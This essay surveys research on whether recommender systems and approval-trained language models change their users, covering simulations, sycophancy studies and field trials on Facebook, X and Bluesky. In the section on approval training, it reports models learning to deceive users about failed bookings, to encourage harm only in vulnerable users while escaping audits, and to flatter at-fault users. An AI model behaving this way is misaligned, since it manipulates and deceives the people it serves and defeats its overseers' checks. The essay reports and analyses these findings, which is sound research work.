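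Krueger and colleagues' news simulation applied the same idea to recommendation. At each step, a simulated user arrives, the system chooses an article for the top position, and the user clicks on an article. Seeing the top article always increases that type of user's interest in its topic. Users who like what they see return more often, and the others return less often. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without. Population-based training made the systems accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained.

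The extra shift appeared only in systems with accuracy above 60%. Below that level, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training. This gives some support to Russell's worry about more intelligent algorithms, but only within one toy simulation. The researchers stress that shift happens there "by construction", since their rules make every exposure increase interest. They found that changing the training method can increase the shift while the stated objective stays the same.

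A remedy called context swapping was also tested. It moves each system to a different copy of the environment at every step so that the system cannot benefit from changes it has caused. This greatly reduced the problem in the simple tests but did not work in the news simulation.

A system that explicitly optimises for long-run engagement has a more direct incentive to change its users. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023; first circulated in 2021) examines this case and turns the forum commenter's question into a formal definition. It defines user tampering as "learnable" if a system can increase its expected reward by influencing a user's hidden opinions. A system "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations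 could not affect preferences.

The simulation has five users, who each receive 30 political posts. Each post comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user begins with a 0.4 probability of clicking on a left-wing post and a 0.1 probability of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. When a partisan user sees a post from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75. This rule simplifies a finding by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

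Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender system with Q-learning, which uses trial and error to estimate the long-run reward of each choice in each situation. With left-wing users, the trained system spent most of the first quarter showing centrist and left-wing posts, and the users' responses revealed which way they leaned. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked on but which pushed them further left. For most of the second half it showed left-wing posts, which they were by then much more likely to click on. Right-wing users received the same pattern with left and right swapped. The centrist, whom no post could polarise, mostly received posts that suited their original preferences.

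The second quarter is the best evidence of tampering, because a system maximising immediate clicks would not show a post with a 10% chance of a click when another had a 40% chance. The change in the user therefore does explain the strategy that training produced here, although the commenter guessed otherwise about real feeds. The result does not show the kind of planning that Shah and Vendrov argued about, since Q-learning can find such a sequence by trying it many times. The system also used the strategy on four users who were not in its training, but its only input was counts of recommendations and clicks, and these users' counts would have resembled those from training.

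The researchers also tried a crude alternative that chose the first ten posts at random and then recommended only the source with the best average. Its total reward was similar. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because repeated training runs produced the polarising strategy even though a safer one achieved about the same reward. One could also conclude, more hopefully, that an operator in this simulation could give up tampering with almost no loss of reward. However, the alternative's random phase would still polarise some users by chance.

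Kasirzadeh and Evans chose basic Q-learning because mathematicians have proved that it eventually reaches the best strategy. The deep-learning versions that suit a large platform are not guaranteed to do so. The simulation therefore shows what the best strategy is in a very small world, and Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that it is weaker evidence of how tampering would appear on a real platform.

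### Predicting a shift before release

The researchers in both studies wrote the rules of preference change by hand. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and colleagues, including Dragan and Russell, asked whether an operator could instead learn these rules from its own records and use them to test a new recommender system before releasing it. The operator trains a neural network on records of which items users saw and which they chose, to estimate the preferences behind those choices. The operator can then simulate how the same users would respond to the new system, feeding each simulated choice back into the network as if it had happened.

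The researchers again used simulated users, because checking the estimates required knowing users' true preferences. Each user's preference was a direction on a circle, and everyone started near 130 degrees. Around 80 and 270 degrees, users chose less randomly, so a system could get more engagement by moving them there, as in Russell's argument about predictability. Preferences changed according to a model from economics in which people partly adopt the tastes they expect to be easiest to satisfy. The researchers trained the network on 7,500 histories of ten steps each.

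Carroll and colleagues did not try to define a bad shift. They listed some shifts that they were willing to treat as safe and measured how far a system departed from them. One measure was how well the items a user chose would have suited the preferences they started with. Another was how well those items would have suited the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations, which the researchers called "natural" shifts. They also trained versions that received a penalty for doing badly on these measures. With full knowledge of the true rules, the average totals were:

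| Measure | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic with penalty | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Fit with initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Fit with "natural" preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system earned 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but with items that would have had no value to users as they were at the start. The myopic system pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. The penalty largely corrected the long-horizon system but reduced its engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, though the manager of a feed would probably consider it substantial.

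When the researchers replaced the true rules with the network's estimates, the penalised system still scored higher, so an operator using the method would have made the right choice. But the estimates overrated the harmful system. In one comparison, the unpenalised long-horizon system had an estimated combined score of 7.17 on the three measures, when its true score was 3.36. The researchers also say that they chose a setup in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate, so the results don't show how often that happens elsewhere.

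*SimUSER* (2025) uses language models to simulate users. In one test, 50 simulated users scrolled through a service that recommended only action and horror films, then rated 500 films chosen at random. They tended to give action and horror films higher ratings, particularly after more than 20 pages, and gave very different genres lower ratings. *SimUSER* presents this as a successful reproduction of a known effect, in which people come to like what they see often, and calls for more validation. But language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people respond to films, so the simulated users may show the expected effect whether or not real viewers would.

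*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) assumes that users sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting too far. Under certain conditions, the recommendations eventually stop directly affecting such a user's opinion. The user may prefer this outcome even though they consume less content. Real people probably include some of these users and some of the more passive kind in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, but neither model shows how many there are of each. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) warns that modelling choices critically shape a simulation's results.

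### Language models trained on users' approval

Companies can also train language models on users' reactions, for example by rewarding replies that receive a thumbs-up. Approval is then a proxy objective, much as engagement is for a feed. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model might learn from such training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, other language models judged whether those users would approve, and the researchers trained the model on the conversations with the highest and lowest approval.

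When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged users who wanted to use drugs or commit violence, because they responded well to encouragement. In another setting, a booking tool failed without users' knowledge, and they disliked hearing about the error. The model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, or to suggest they might not want to travel.

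The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy setting vulnerable in this way. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% and to give everyone else appropriate advice. The background text described vulnerable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted when the researchers removed that description. An auditor who read a random sample of such a model's conversations might find almost nothing wrong. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also showed little or no change.

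Adding safety examples to the training data, even until they made up 75% of it, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved scores on the standard tests. Using a second language model to remove conversations it flagged as harmful from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model being trained stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to discourage people from booking, which the second model was less likely to detect.

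These results complicate the account of the horizon above. Most of the harmful behaviour emerged in conversations of only one or two steps, because users approved of it at once. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm, which they attributed to unstable training. A long horizon gives a system a reason to accept a loss now in order to change someone, but a system can gain immediately by exploiting a weakness the person already has. Only one of the four settings involved something like an investment, in which the model gained by persuading an undecided user to try something harmful, because the user enjoyed it and rated later replies more highly. The researchers call this setup unrealistic.

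The researchers used simulated users, partly because it could be unethical to train a model on real people's drug problems. They argue that their findings matter as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful replies, which seems likely. But the simulated users were probably more consistent than real ones, and a model learns a rare pattern more easily when its examples are alike.

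In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a model can't identify which users want approval. They used an existing system for training empathetic chatbots, in which a language model plays a person with a problem and reports how the conversation makes them feel. About a quarter of these simulated people privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The researchers varied that share between 0 and 50% while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model.

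The test used 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were to blame. Other forum members had judged half of the posters to be at fault. Before training, the model told about 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong. Training without approval-seeking users left this figure almost unchanged. Each increase of ten percentage points in the share of such users raised it by three or four points, as the model became more likely to approve of all posters, at fault or not.

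It had not become worse at telling who was at fault. It also approved more often of people who had done nothing wrong, so the gap between the groups did not shrink. Zhang and colleagues compare this to lowering a bar. Approval of at-fault posters rose even when they explicitly asked to be told if they were in the wrong. Averaged over the runs in which at least a quarter of the users sought approval, it rose by 11 points with this request and by 13 without it.

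When the researchers gave the model each user's goal during training, its behaviour looked much more like the targeting that Williams and colleagues found. The model approved of at least 96% of the people who sought approval, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with at-fault users who had other goals. Systems trained on the same mixture of people may therefore cause different kinds of harm depending on what information they have about each user. A feed can use years of someone's viewing history, which makes targeting easier. But viewing history reveals a person's goal less directly than a written statement of it, and neither study tested a feed.

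The findings have some support outside the simulations. Zhang and colleagues looked at six publicly available models that other groups had trained for empathy. Five of them approved more often than their base models did of posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty. The researchers had predicted this result for two of the models, but it held for only one of those. The models also differed in their training data and methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of approval-seeking users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than humans did, and warned that training on positive feedback could amplify this. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for people's well-being, notes that OpenAI had to withdraw updates that made its models too flattering.

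These experiments bear on the test of proto-loss-of-control mostly by showing whether a system can raise its proxy at its users' expense. They provide less evidence about whether it does so by changing those users, since a person who wanted approval before a conversation and received it may not have changed.

### Which changes are illegitimate?

Many preference shifts are welcome, as when a feed introduces someone to jazz. The difficulty is deciding which ones count against the system.

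Using a person's initial preferences as the standard would make almost any education look suspicious. Someone who reads about a war may want different news the following week, and a feed that ignored this would serve them badly. Carroll and colleagues avoid this problem by using "natural" preferences, which can change, but they define natural change as whatever would happen under random recommendations, which nobody normally lives with. A random feed would show a Spanish speaker videos in Finnish, and there is no obvious reason to trust the tastes that would result.

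Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, propose asking about people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their other preferences. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he feels he is missing out. A feed that gradually gave him a taste for mushrooms would satisfy his meta-preference, while one that deepened someone's unwanted gambling habit would go against theirs. An analysis that measured only how far preferences had moved might not distinguish the two cases.

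Ashton and Franklin add that people also care how a change comes about. Someone might be happy to become more interested in politics by reading, but not because a company wanted them to watch more advertisements. They suggest that a system could warn people about the likely effect of a recommendation and ask for consent, much as film classifications warn viewers. The system would have to predict that effect, which Carroll and colleagues' method only begins to make possible. Ashton and Franklin also admit that a system could change people's meta-preferences first and then satisfy them honestly. For example, someone who had come to want a gambling habit would consent to recommendations that encouraged one.

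Operators rarely have the information this proposal requires. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that behavioural signals correlate poorly with second-order desires, a philosopher's term for roughly what meta-preferences are. Someone who watches one video instead of another may prefer videos like it or may simply have found it more eye-catching, and the click is the same either way. An operator could ask its users directly, but people do not always know what they want, and how a question is asked can affect the answer.

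Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people may have no settled preferences to discover. They describe preferences as having layers, from momentary urges through practical goals and personal identity to lasting values. These layers can conflict, and people form them partly through the tools they use. Since any feed design will influence this process, Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern that influence over time, so that people's values stay coherent and are ones they would endorse on reflection. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) similarly argues that leaving preference change out of a model doesn't solve the problem, because a system that ignores its effects on people still has them.

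Krueger and colleagues draw a useful distinction between giving a system no incentive to change people and giving it an incentive to keep them as they are, and they think the former is often better. In a feed without an incentive to change people, a good argument could still change someone's mind. This approach requires no theory of which changes are good, although the failure of context swapping in the news simulation shows how hard it can be to remove the incentive in practice.

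Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find that definitions of manipulation draw on four elements: whether the system had an incentive to influence the person, whether it intended to, whether the influence was hidden, and whether it did harm. By intent they mean that the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective, without claiming that it has a mind. Kasirzadeh and Evans's polarising system clearly had an incentive, and its users would not have known what it was doing. Whether it had intent is debatable, since it had only learned which choices were rewarded. Whether it did harm depends on how bad it is to become more partisan, which the simulation did not model.

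The test for proto-loss-of-control does not require intent or secrecy, but it can't avoid the dispute entirely because it depends on whether users are worse off. Someone whose feed has made them an enthusiastic extremist may say they are better off, even though they would have been horrified two years earlier. Measures such as sleep, debt or lost friendships can help because people with very different opinions often agree about them. For a purely political change, there may be no measure that the person would accept both before and after it.

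### What the simulations leave open

The results depend heavily on the rules for how users change. In the example with the provocative item, one exposure raises the probability of a click from 0.3 to 0.7. If the probability rose only to 0.41, always showing the provocative item would yield 3.99 expected clicks over ten steps, slightly fewer than the neutral item's 4.0, and the incentive to show it would disappear. The polarising strategy in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation likewise works only because seeing the other side's posts makes users more partisan. If those posts made users more moderate, the same training would not favour that strategy.

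Learning the rules from real data, as Carroll and colleagues propose, would reduce this dependence but not remove it. The method still requires an assumption about how a person's preferences produce their choices. The data may also fit more than one explanation. When someone starts clicking on a new kind of item, the feed may have given them a new taste, or it may have started showing items that match a taste they already had, as *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) suggests.

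An incentive also doesn't prove that a deployed system acts on it. Carroll and colleagues note in their paper on manipulation that limited data, insufficient training or a suboptimal strategy may stop a system from maximising its reward. Learning was easier for the simulated systems because they could repeat short episodes as often as needed with a handful of users who always followed the same rules. A real feed's algorithm has to detect its own small influence on people who are also influenced by friends, new jobs and television. Real feeds have far more data, however, and some companies have applied reinforcement learning to their products. Facebook's engineers, for example, have used it to decide how often to send notifications. The incentive is therefore realistic, but none of these studies measures how strongly a deployed feed responds to it.

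The simulations show that a machine doesn't need to be very intelligent to learn to change people in ways that increase its reward. Basic Q-learning did this to simulated users, using only counts of posts and clicks. This supports Russell's basic mechanism against the objection that it is science fiction. It offers much less support for treating feeds as small versions of Bostrom's superintelligence, because none of the experiments tested whether a system would resist correction. The researchers could change the reward and retrain the system whenever they liked.

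An operator could test for tampering on a real platform by training one ranking model for immediate responses and another for engagement over several months, then assigning users to them at random. If the long-horizon model kept showing people items they were unlikely to click on, and those people's tastes later moved in a direction that raised engagement, the pattern would be hard to explain without tampering. The operator would need to measure users' preferences outside the feed before and after the experiment to rule out that the model had only discovered tastes they already had.

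## What experiments on live platforms have found

In trials on real platforms, researchers have asked what changes when people see a different feed, usually a chronological one that shows the newest posts first. This is a simpler question than whether a ranking model tampers with its users. The trials below can show whether people who saw a feed changed, but not whether the feed learned to change them, because none compared a myopic model with a long-horizon one.

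A feed might affect what people see, how they feel and how long they stay, or what they come to believe and want. People arguing about social media often confuse these effects, treating evidence that feeds show people more angry posts as evidence that feeds make society angrier. The experiments support the first claim much better than the second.

### How the trials worked

The best-known trial took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly moved some consenting users from the default ranked feeds to chronological ones and followed both groups for up to three months. Because the assignment was random, the groups should have been alike at the start, and a later difference between them is probably due to the feed.

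That study needed the help of Meta, which owns both platforms. Researchers have since found ways to run experiments without the operator. X, formerly Twitter, let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so for *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid people to stay on the one they were randomly assigned. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) wrote a browser extension that intercepts a user's X feed and has a server reorder the posts before the user sees them. *Science* published a later version in 2025. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, by Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), extended the technique to Facebook and Reddit. William Brady's team built its own feeds on Bluesky, whose open design allows this. Northwestern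 University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes the results.

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each user first and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They then asked the user about every tweet in random order. The study, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, measured reactions to individual posts and did not assign anyone to a different feed.

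| Study | Participants | Time | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | 806 Twitter users | Two weeks of surveys, February 2023 | Engagement-ranked and newest tweets |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 X users | Seven weeks, summer 2023 | X's algorithmic and chronological feeds |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 X users | Ten days, summer 2024, the last seven with a changed feed | Usual feed, and feeds with fewer or more hostile political posts |
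| Northwestern University | 2,000 Bluesky users | Eight weeks around the 2024 US election | Engagement-ranked, chronological and "diversified extremity" feeds |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit | Six months, September 2024 to February 2025 | Default ranking and five alternatives |

### What people see

On Twitter and Bluesky, ranking by engagement made feeds angrier. Researchers usually report such effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much something varies. A treatment that raises a bell-shaped outcome by 0.2 SD moves a person from the middle of the range to about the 58th percentile. Milli and colleagues found that the tweets Twitter's algorithm chose expressed 0.47 SD more anger than the newest tweets, and 0.75 SD more among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, both by 0.24 SD. The newest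 tweets came from accounts that people had chosen to follow, so those choices alone cannot explain the difference.

Before the 2024 election, the engagement-ranked feed on Bluesky showed users roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed did. After the election, it showed them nearly 80% more. Brady's team also tested a "diversified extremity" feed, which gave less prominence to people who post constantly and to posts likely to be toxic. Users saw less outrage and toxicity in this feed than in the engagement-ranked one.

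X's algorithm changed the mix of sources as well as the tone. Gauthier and colleagues found that posts from news organisations made up about 27% of the chronological feed but only 11% of the algorithmic one. The share from political activists rose from about 22% to 27%, and the share of entertainment posts also rose. Conservative posts gained more share than liberal ones. Posts in the algorithmic feed had, on average, nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed.

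Letting people choose what they see would not necessarily make their feeds calmer or more balanced. Milli and colleagues had each user rate about 20 tweets, then built a new timeline from the ten the user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and partisanship, but mostly because it left out tweets from the user's opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. With only about 20 tweets per user, the researchers could not test whether people would welcome civil posts from opponents if there were more of them.

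The results for Facebook and Instagram are more mixed. Guess and colleagues reported that people on chronological feeds saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms than people on ranked feeds, but less uncivil content on Facebook.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) later challenged the finding about untrustworthy content in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*. After the 2020 election, Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm to stop false claims of voter fraud from spreading. Bagchi and colleagues showed that these changes reduced misinformation in the control group, which was using the ranked feed. As an invented example, suppose a ranked feed normally shows someone ten misleading posts a week and a chronological feed shows eight. If emergency measures cut the ranked feed's figure to five, a trial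 held that week will make ranking appear to reduce misinformation.

According to University College Dublin, Meta funded the original study and supplied 12 of its co-authors, although the study states that Meta had no right to approve the results before publication. Courthouse News reported that *Science* published the criticism with an editorial by its editor-in-chief and a letter from the original researchers.

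The criticism means that for part of the trial, Guess and colleagues were comparing the chronological feed with an unusually restrained version of Facebook's ranking. A comparison with the ordinary version might have produced a different result. Because the criticism is about what people saw, it gives no direct reason to think that the researchers measured people's attitudes wrongly.

### How people feel and how long they stay

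Ranked feeds keep people on a platform. Guess and colleagues found that users who moved to chronological feeds spent substantially less time on Facebook and Instagram. On X, Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one scored 0.14 SD higher on a combined measure of engagement than those who stayed. Engagement was about 0.06 SD lower among people who switched in the other direction, but that difference could be due to chance.

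An operator may not need to show people hostile posts to keep them on the platform. ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) explains that critics suspect otherwise because platforms earn most of their revenue from advertising and so need people to stay and look at ads. Stray and colleagues cite a field experiment by George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues as causal evidence that toxic content gets more engagement. However, in the 2024 version of their study, Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones.

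Stray and colleagues tested whether feeds could be made less divisive without losing users. Two of their five rankings moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of them also moved down insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans, and a fourth replaced them with posts that supporters of both parties would probably value. The fifth added items from 95 credible news organisations with a range of political views. On average, the five rankings reduced active use of Facebook by 22 seconds a day and of Reddit by 12 seconds, but raised active use of X by 19 seconds. These changes are tiny, but the increase on X suggests that its existing ranking did not maximise the time people spent there.

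Feeds also affect people's moods, at least briefly. Piccardi and colleagues placed surveys inside the feed. People who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more reported about 5 points more. Sadness followed the same pattern, with changes of about 4 points. After the experiment, the researchers asked people about their emotions over the previous week and found no significant difference, so the effect probably did not last.

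The Twitter study offers some evidence that engagement ranking meets the first condition for proto-loss-of-control, which is that a system raises engagement at its users' expense. Milli and colleagues cite the company's internal tests as evidence that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Yet users wanted the political tweets it selected less than those in the chronological timeline, by 0.18 SD. The tweets it selected also made them angrier, sadder and more anxious. But those tweets made them happier too, and users slightly preferred the ranking's selection overall, by 0.06 SD, so a defender of the ranking could reasonably cite the same study.

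The trials on wellbeing give the condition less support. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on life satisfaction from switching X's algorithm on or off, and Stray and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing after months of using alternative feeds. People with the alternative feeds reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD. Most of this difference came from two rankings, one that added news and one that added posts challenging stereotypes. Both brought in posts from accounts that people did not follow, which may have displaced things they wanted to read. On Bluesky, by contrast, users of the diversified feed enjoyed the platform more after the election than users of the engagement-ranked feed.

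None of these results measures compulsive use. To measure it, researchers would have to ask participants how long they meant to stay, whether they had tried to cut down, and what they gave up to keep scrolling. They would also need to look separately at people who already struggle to stop.

### What people come to believe or want

Much of the research on beliefs concerns affective polarisation, meaning hostility towards people who support the other party. Researchers often measure it by asking people how warmly they feel towards each party on a scale from 0 to 100.

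On Facebook and Instagram, chronological feeds had no detectable effect on affective polarisation or other political attitudes. Other trials in the collaboration with Meta reduced reshared posts, showed people less from like-minded sources, or removed political advertisements, but none measurably reduced polarisation. Garcia (2023) concluded in a *Nature* commentary, *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, that the findings show the limits of changing feed algorithms to reduce polarisation.

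The result for chronological feeds is evidence against the learned ranking being the cause of users' polarisation. Leaving the platform altogether seems to have more effect. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised. A similar experiment in 2020 reduced support for Donald Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

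The trial on X suggests that switching off a ranking might do so little because its earlier effects on people's views may persist. About 1,200 participants had been using the chronological feed, and the researchers randomly moved roughly half of them to the algorithmic one. After seven weeks, this group's views on policy and current events were 0.12 SD more conservative than those of people who stayed. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky. The other 3,800 or so had been using the algorithmic feed, and moving half of them to the chronological one had an estimated effect close to zero. Because this group was three times as large, the researchers would probably have detected a reversal of the same size.

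Gauthier and colleagues think that the accounts people follow explain much of this asymmetry. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began following more conservative activists. The researchers found that, with the algorithm turned off, these people would see about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than people who had never switched from the chronological feed. A user who turns off the algorithm still sees the accounts it introduced. If the same is true of Facebook, years of the algorithm's influence still shaped what people saw after Guess and colleagues moved them to a chronological feed.

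Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed before the trial respond differently to an algorithm than those who accepted the default, perhaps because they want more control over what they read. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they could not adjust for personality.

These results don't fit Russell's claim about predictability well. If X's algorithm gained by making people more extreme, it should have moved Democrats to the left and Republicans to the right. The sample was too small to compare the groups reliably, but the change seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. Affective polarisation and party loyalty did not change. A simpler explanation is that people saw more conservative posts, which persuaded some of them.

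The trial also does not show why the algorithm favoured those posts. It may have learned that they get clicks, or the operator may have wanted them there, in which case the slant would not count as a loss of control. Gauthier and colleagues say that the effects depend partly on the preferences of the platform's owner, but they also cite research showing that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company.

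Reordering a feed can affect polarisation when researchers carefully choose which posts to move. Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to score political posts for eight attitudes, including support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. They counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. One group saw 91% fewer of these posts than its control group and felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party by the end. Another group saw 23% more and felt 2.48 degrees colder. Both 95% confidence intervals are wide and only just exclude zero (0.15 to 4.06 for the warming). The researchers say each change is comparable in size to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between Americans of different parties.

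Stray and colleagues' five alternative rankings reduced the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees. On the full index of affective polarisation, the drop was 0.027 standard deviations, which would move a person from the 50th percentile to the 49th. People felt slightly warmer towards their opponents and slightly cooler towards their own side. Reducing outrage while promoting constructive posts had a significant effect, as did adding news, though adding news did not measurably improve how much people knew about it. The rankings had no significant effect on empathy across party lines or support for partisan violence.

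These findings conflict less with the null results from Facebook than they seem to, because a chronological feed changes many things at once. On Facebook it reduced uncivil content but increased political content, and the effects of these changes may have offset each other. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the amount of hostile political content, so its effect was unlikely to be offset by other changes.

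On Bluesky, the engagement-ranked feed changed what users believed about others more than how they behaved. Its users thought people in their network were more hostile to the other party, and they underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. But they did not post, like or share differently from participants with other feeds. Overestimating others' hostility may still matter for politics, since people who expect hostility may see little point in compromise. The trial did not test for that effect.

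For video, the evidence points towards small effects. A 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* concluded that short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited effects on polarization. Stray and colleagues, however, group this work with laboratory studies on simulated platforms, call the results of such studies inconclusive, and warn that they may not carry over to ordinary use. Research that followed real YouTube viewers also weakened the popular claim that recommendations lead ordinary people down a "rabbit hole". Milli and colleagues note that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other websites.

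Few of these studies measured what people want rather than what they think about politics. The result closest to a preference shift is that people on X followed new accounts. The feed may have given them a taste for conservative activism, or it may have helped people who already had that taste find someone to follow. To meet the second condition for proto-loss-of-control, the change in users would also have to help produce the extra engagement. Gauthier and colleagues found both a change in users and more engagement but did not show that one caused the other.

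### What a short trial on individuals cannot detect

A trial compares people with one feed to people with another, so it cannot detect an effect that reaches both groups equally. Let *D* be 1 for a person with an engagement-ranked feed and 0 for a person without one, and let *S* be the share of the whole population with such a feed. Suppose that a person's warmth towards the other party is

*Y* = *a* + *bD* + *cS*

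Here *a* is the person's warmth if nobody used the feed, *b* is the effect of using it oneself, and *c* is the effect of living in a society where everyone uses it. Both groups in a trial live in the same society, so *cS* is the same for both, and the difference between them is *b*. Giving everyone a feed that nobody had before would change each person's warmth by *b* + *c*. Suppose *b* is −1 degree and *c* is −6. The trial will correctly find that using the feed lowers a person's warmth by 1 degree, but the feed's total effect is to lower everyone's warmth by 7 degrees.

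A large *c* would most likely come from publishers and politicians. If angry posts reach more people, a newspaper editor or a senator's staff may learn to write angrier ones, which all their followers will see, including those with chronological feeds. Milli and colleagues point out that if Twitter's ranking had already led people to write more divisive tweets, the newest tweets in their comparison were also more divisive than they would otherwise have been, and the study underestimated the ranking's effect. Ordinary users also influence one another. Stray and colleagues cite related experiments in which less polarised people shared less polarising content, and they expect a change across a whole platform to have a larger effect than their trial did.

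A researcher could estimate part of *c* by giving whole groups of connected people different feeds, so that publishers in each group faced different incentives. The AEA RCT Registry, which records planned randomised trials, lists a 2026 experiment that includes these broader outcomes. Its researchers plan to compare ranking rules by how strongly attention concentrates on a few news outlets and how far the outlets' market shares diverge between parallel "worlds". But posts disappear from the experiment's feed within 48 hours, so it cannot show what publishers learn over several years.

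Years of earlier exposure are a separate difficulty, because by 2020 many adults had used a ranked feed for most of a decade, and a three-month break might not undo much of its influence. Party loyalty may also be slow to change. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, the University of St.Gallen's article on the X trial, suggests that opinions on current issues shift more quickly than deeper political identities, which could take much longer than a few weeks to change.

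Averages can also hide rare harms. Suppose a feed made 2% of its users, or 20 million people on a platform with a billion users, 20 degrees colder towards their opponents and had no effect on anyone else. The average would fall by only 0.4 degrees. The trial by Piccardi and colleagues could not have detected that change, because its margin of error was about 2 degrees in either direction.

### Why the null results still count

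Some null results are much more informative than others. When Piccardi and colleagues increased hostile posts, treated participants reshared 1.07% of posts, about twice the control group's 0.52%. The difference was not statistically significant, which mainly shows that the trial was too small to measure resharing well. Gauthier and colleagues estimated that switching on X's algorithm had an effect of −0.004 SD on affective polarisation and party loyalty. The published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.04 SD on either side, which rules out all but very small average effects over seven weeks.

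The treatments in these trials were also substantial. Guess and colleagues changed people's feeds enough to considerably reduce their time on the platforms and alter how much political, untrustworthy and uncivil content they saw. If such content quickly made its readers more extreme, some sign of it should have appeared within three months. Anyone who still believes that a feed can radicalise a typical user within weeks has to explain why that didn't happen here.

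The harm may accumulate too slowly for any trial to detect, but an effect that builds up steadily should be larger after six months than after one week. Stray and colleagues ran their experiment about 25 times as long as the treatment period in Piccardi and colleagues' study and found a slightly smaller change in warmth. The comparison is imperfect, because the rankings differed and the longer trial could not alter people's feeds on their phones, but it shows no sign of steady growth. Stray and colleagues also cite industry experience that users generally finish adjusting to a new algorithm in about three months.

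We also cannot assume that effects on society make things worse, because *c* in the formula above could be positive. People who have seen angry posts in their feeds for ten years may have learned to discount them, and some publishers may have gained readers through calmer coverage. A null result provides no evidence about *c* in either direction, so it cannot support the claim that the hidden effect is large and harmful.

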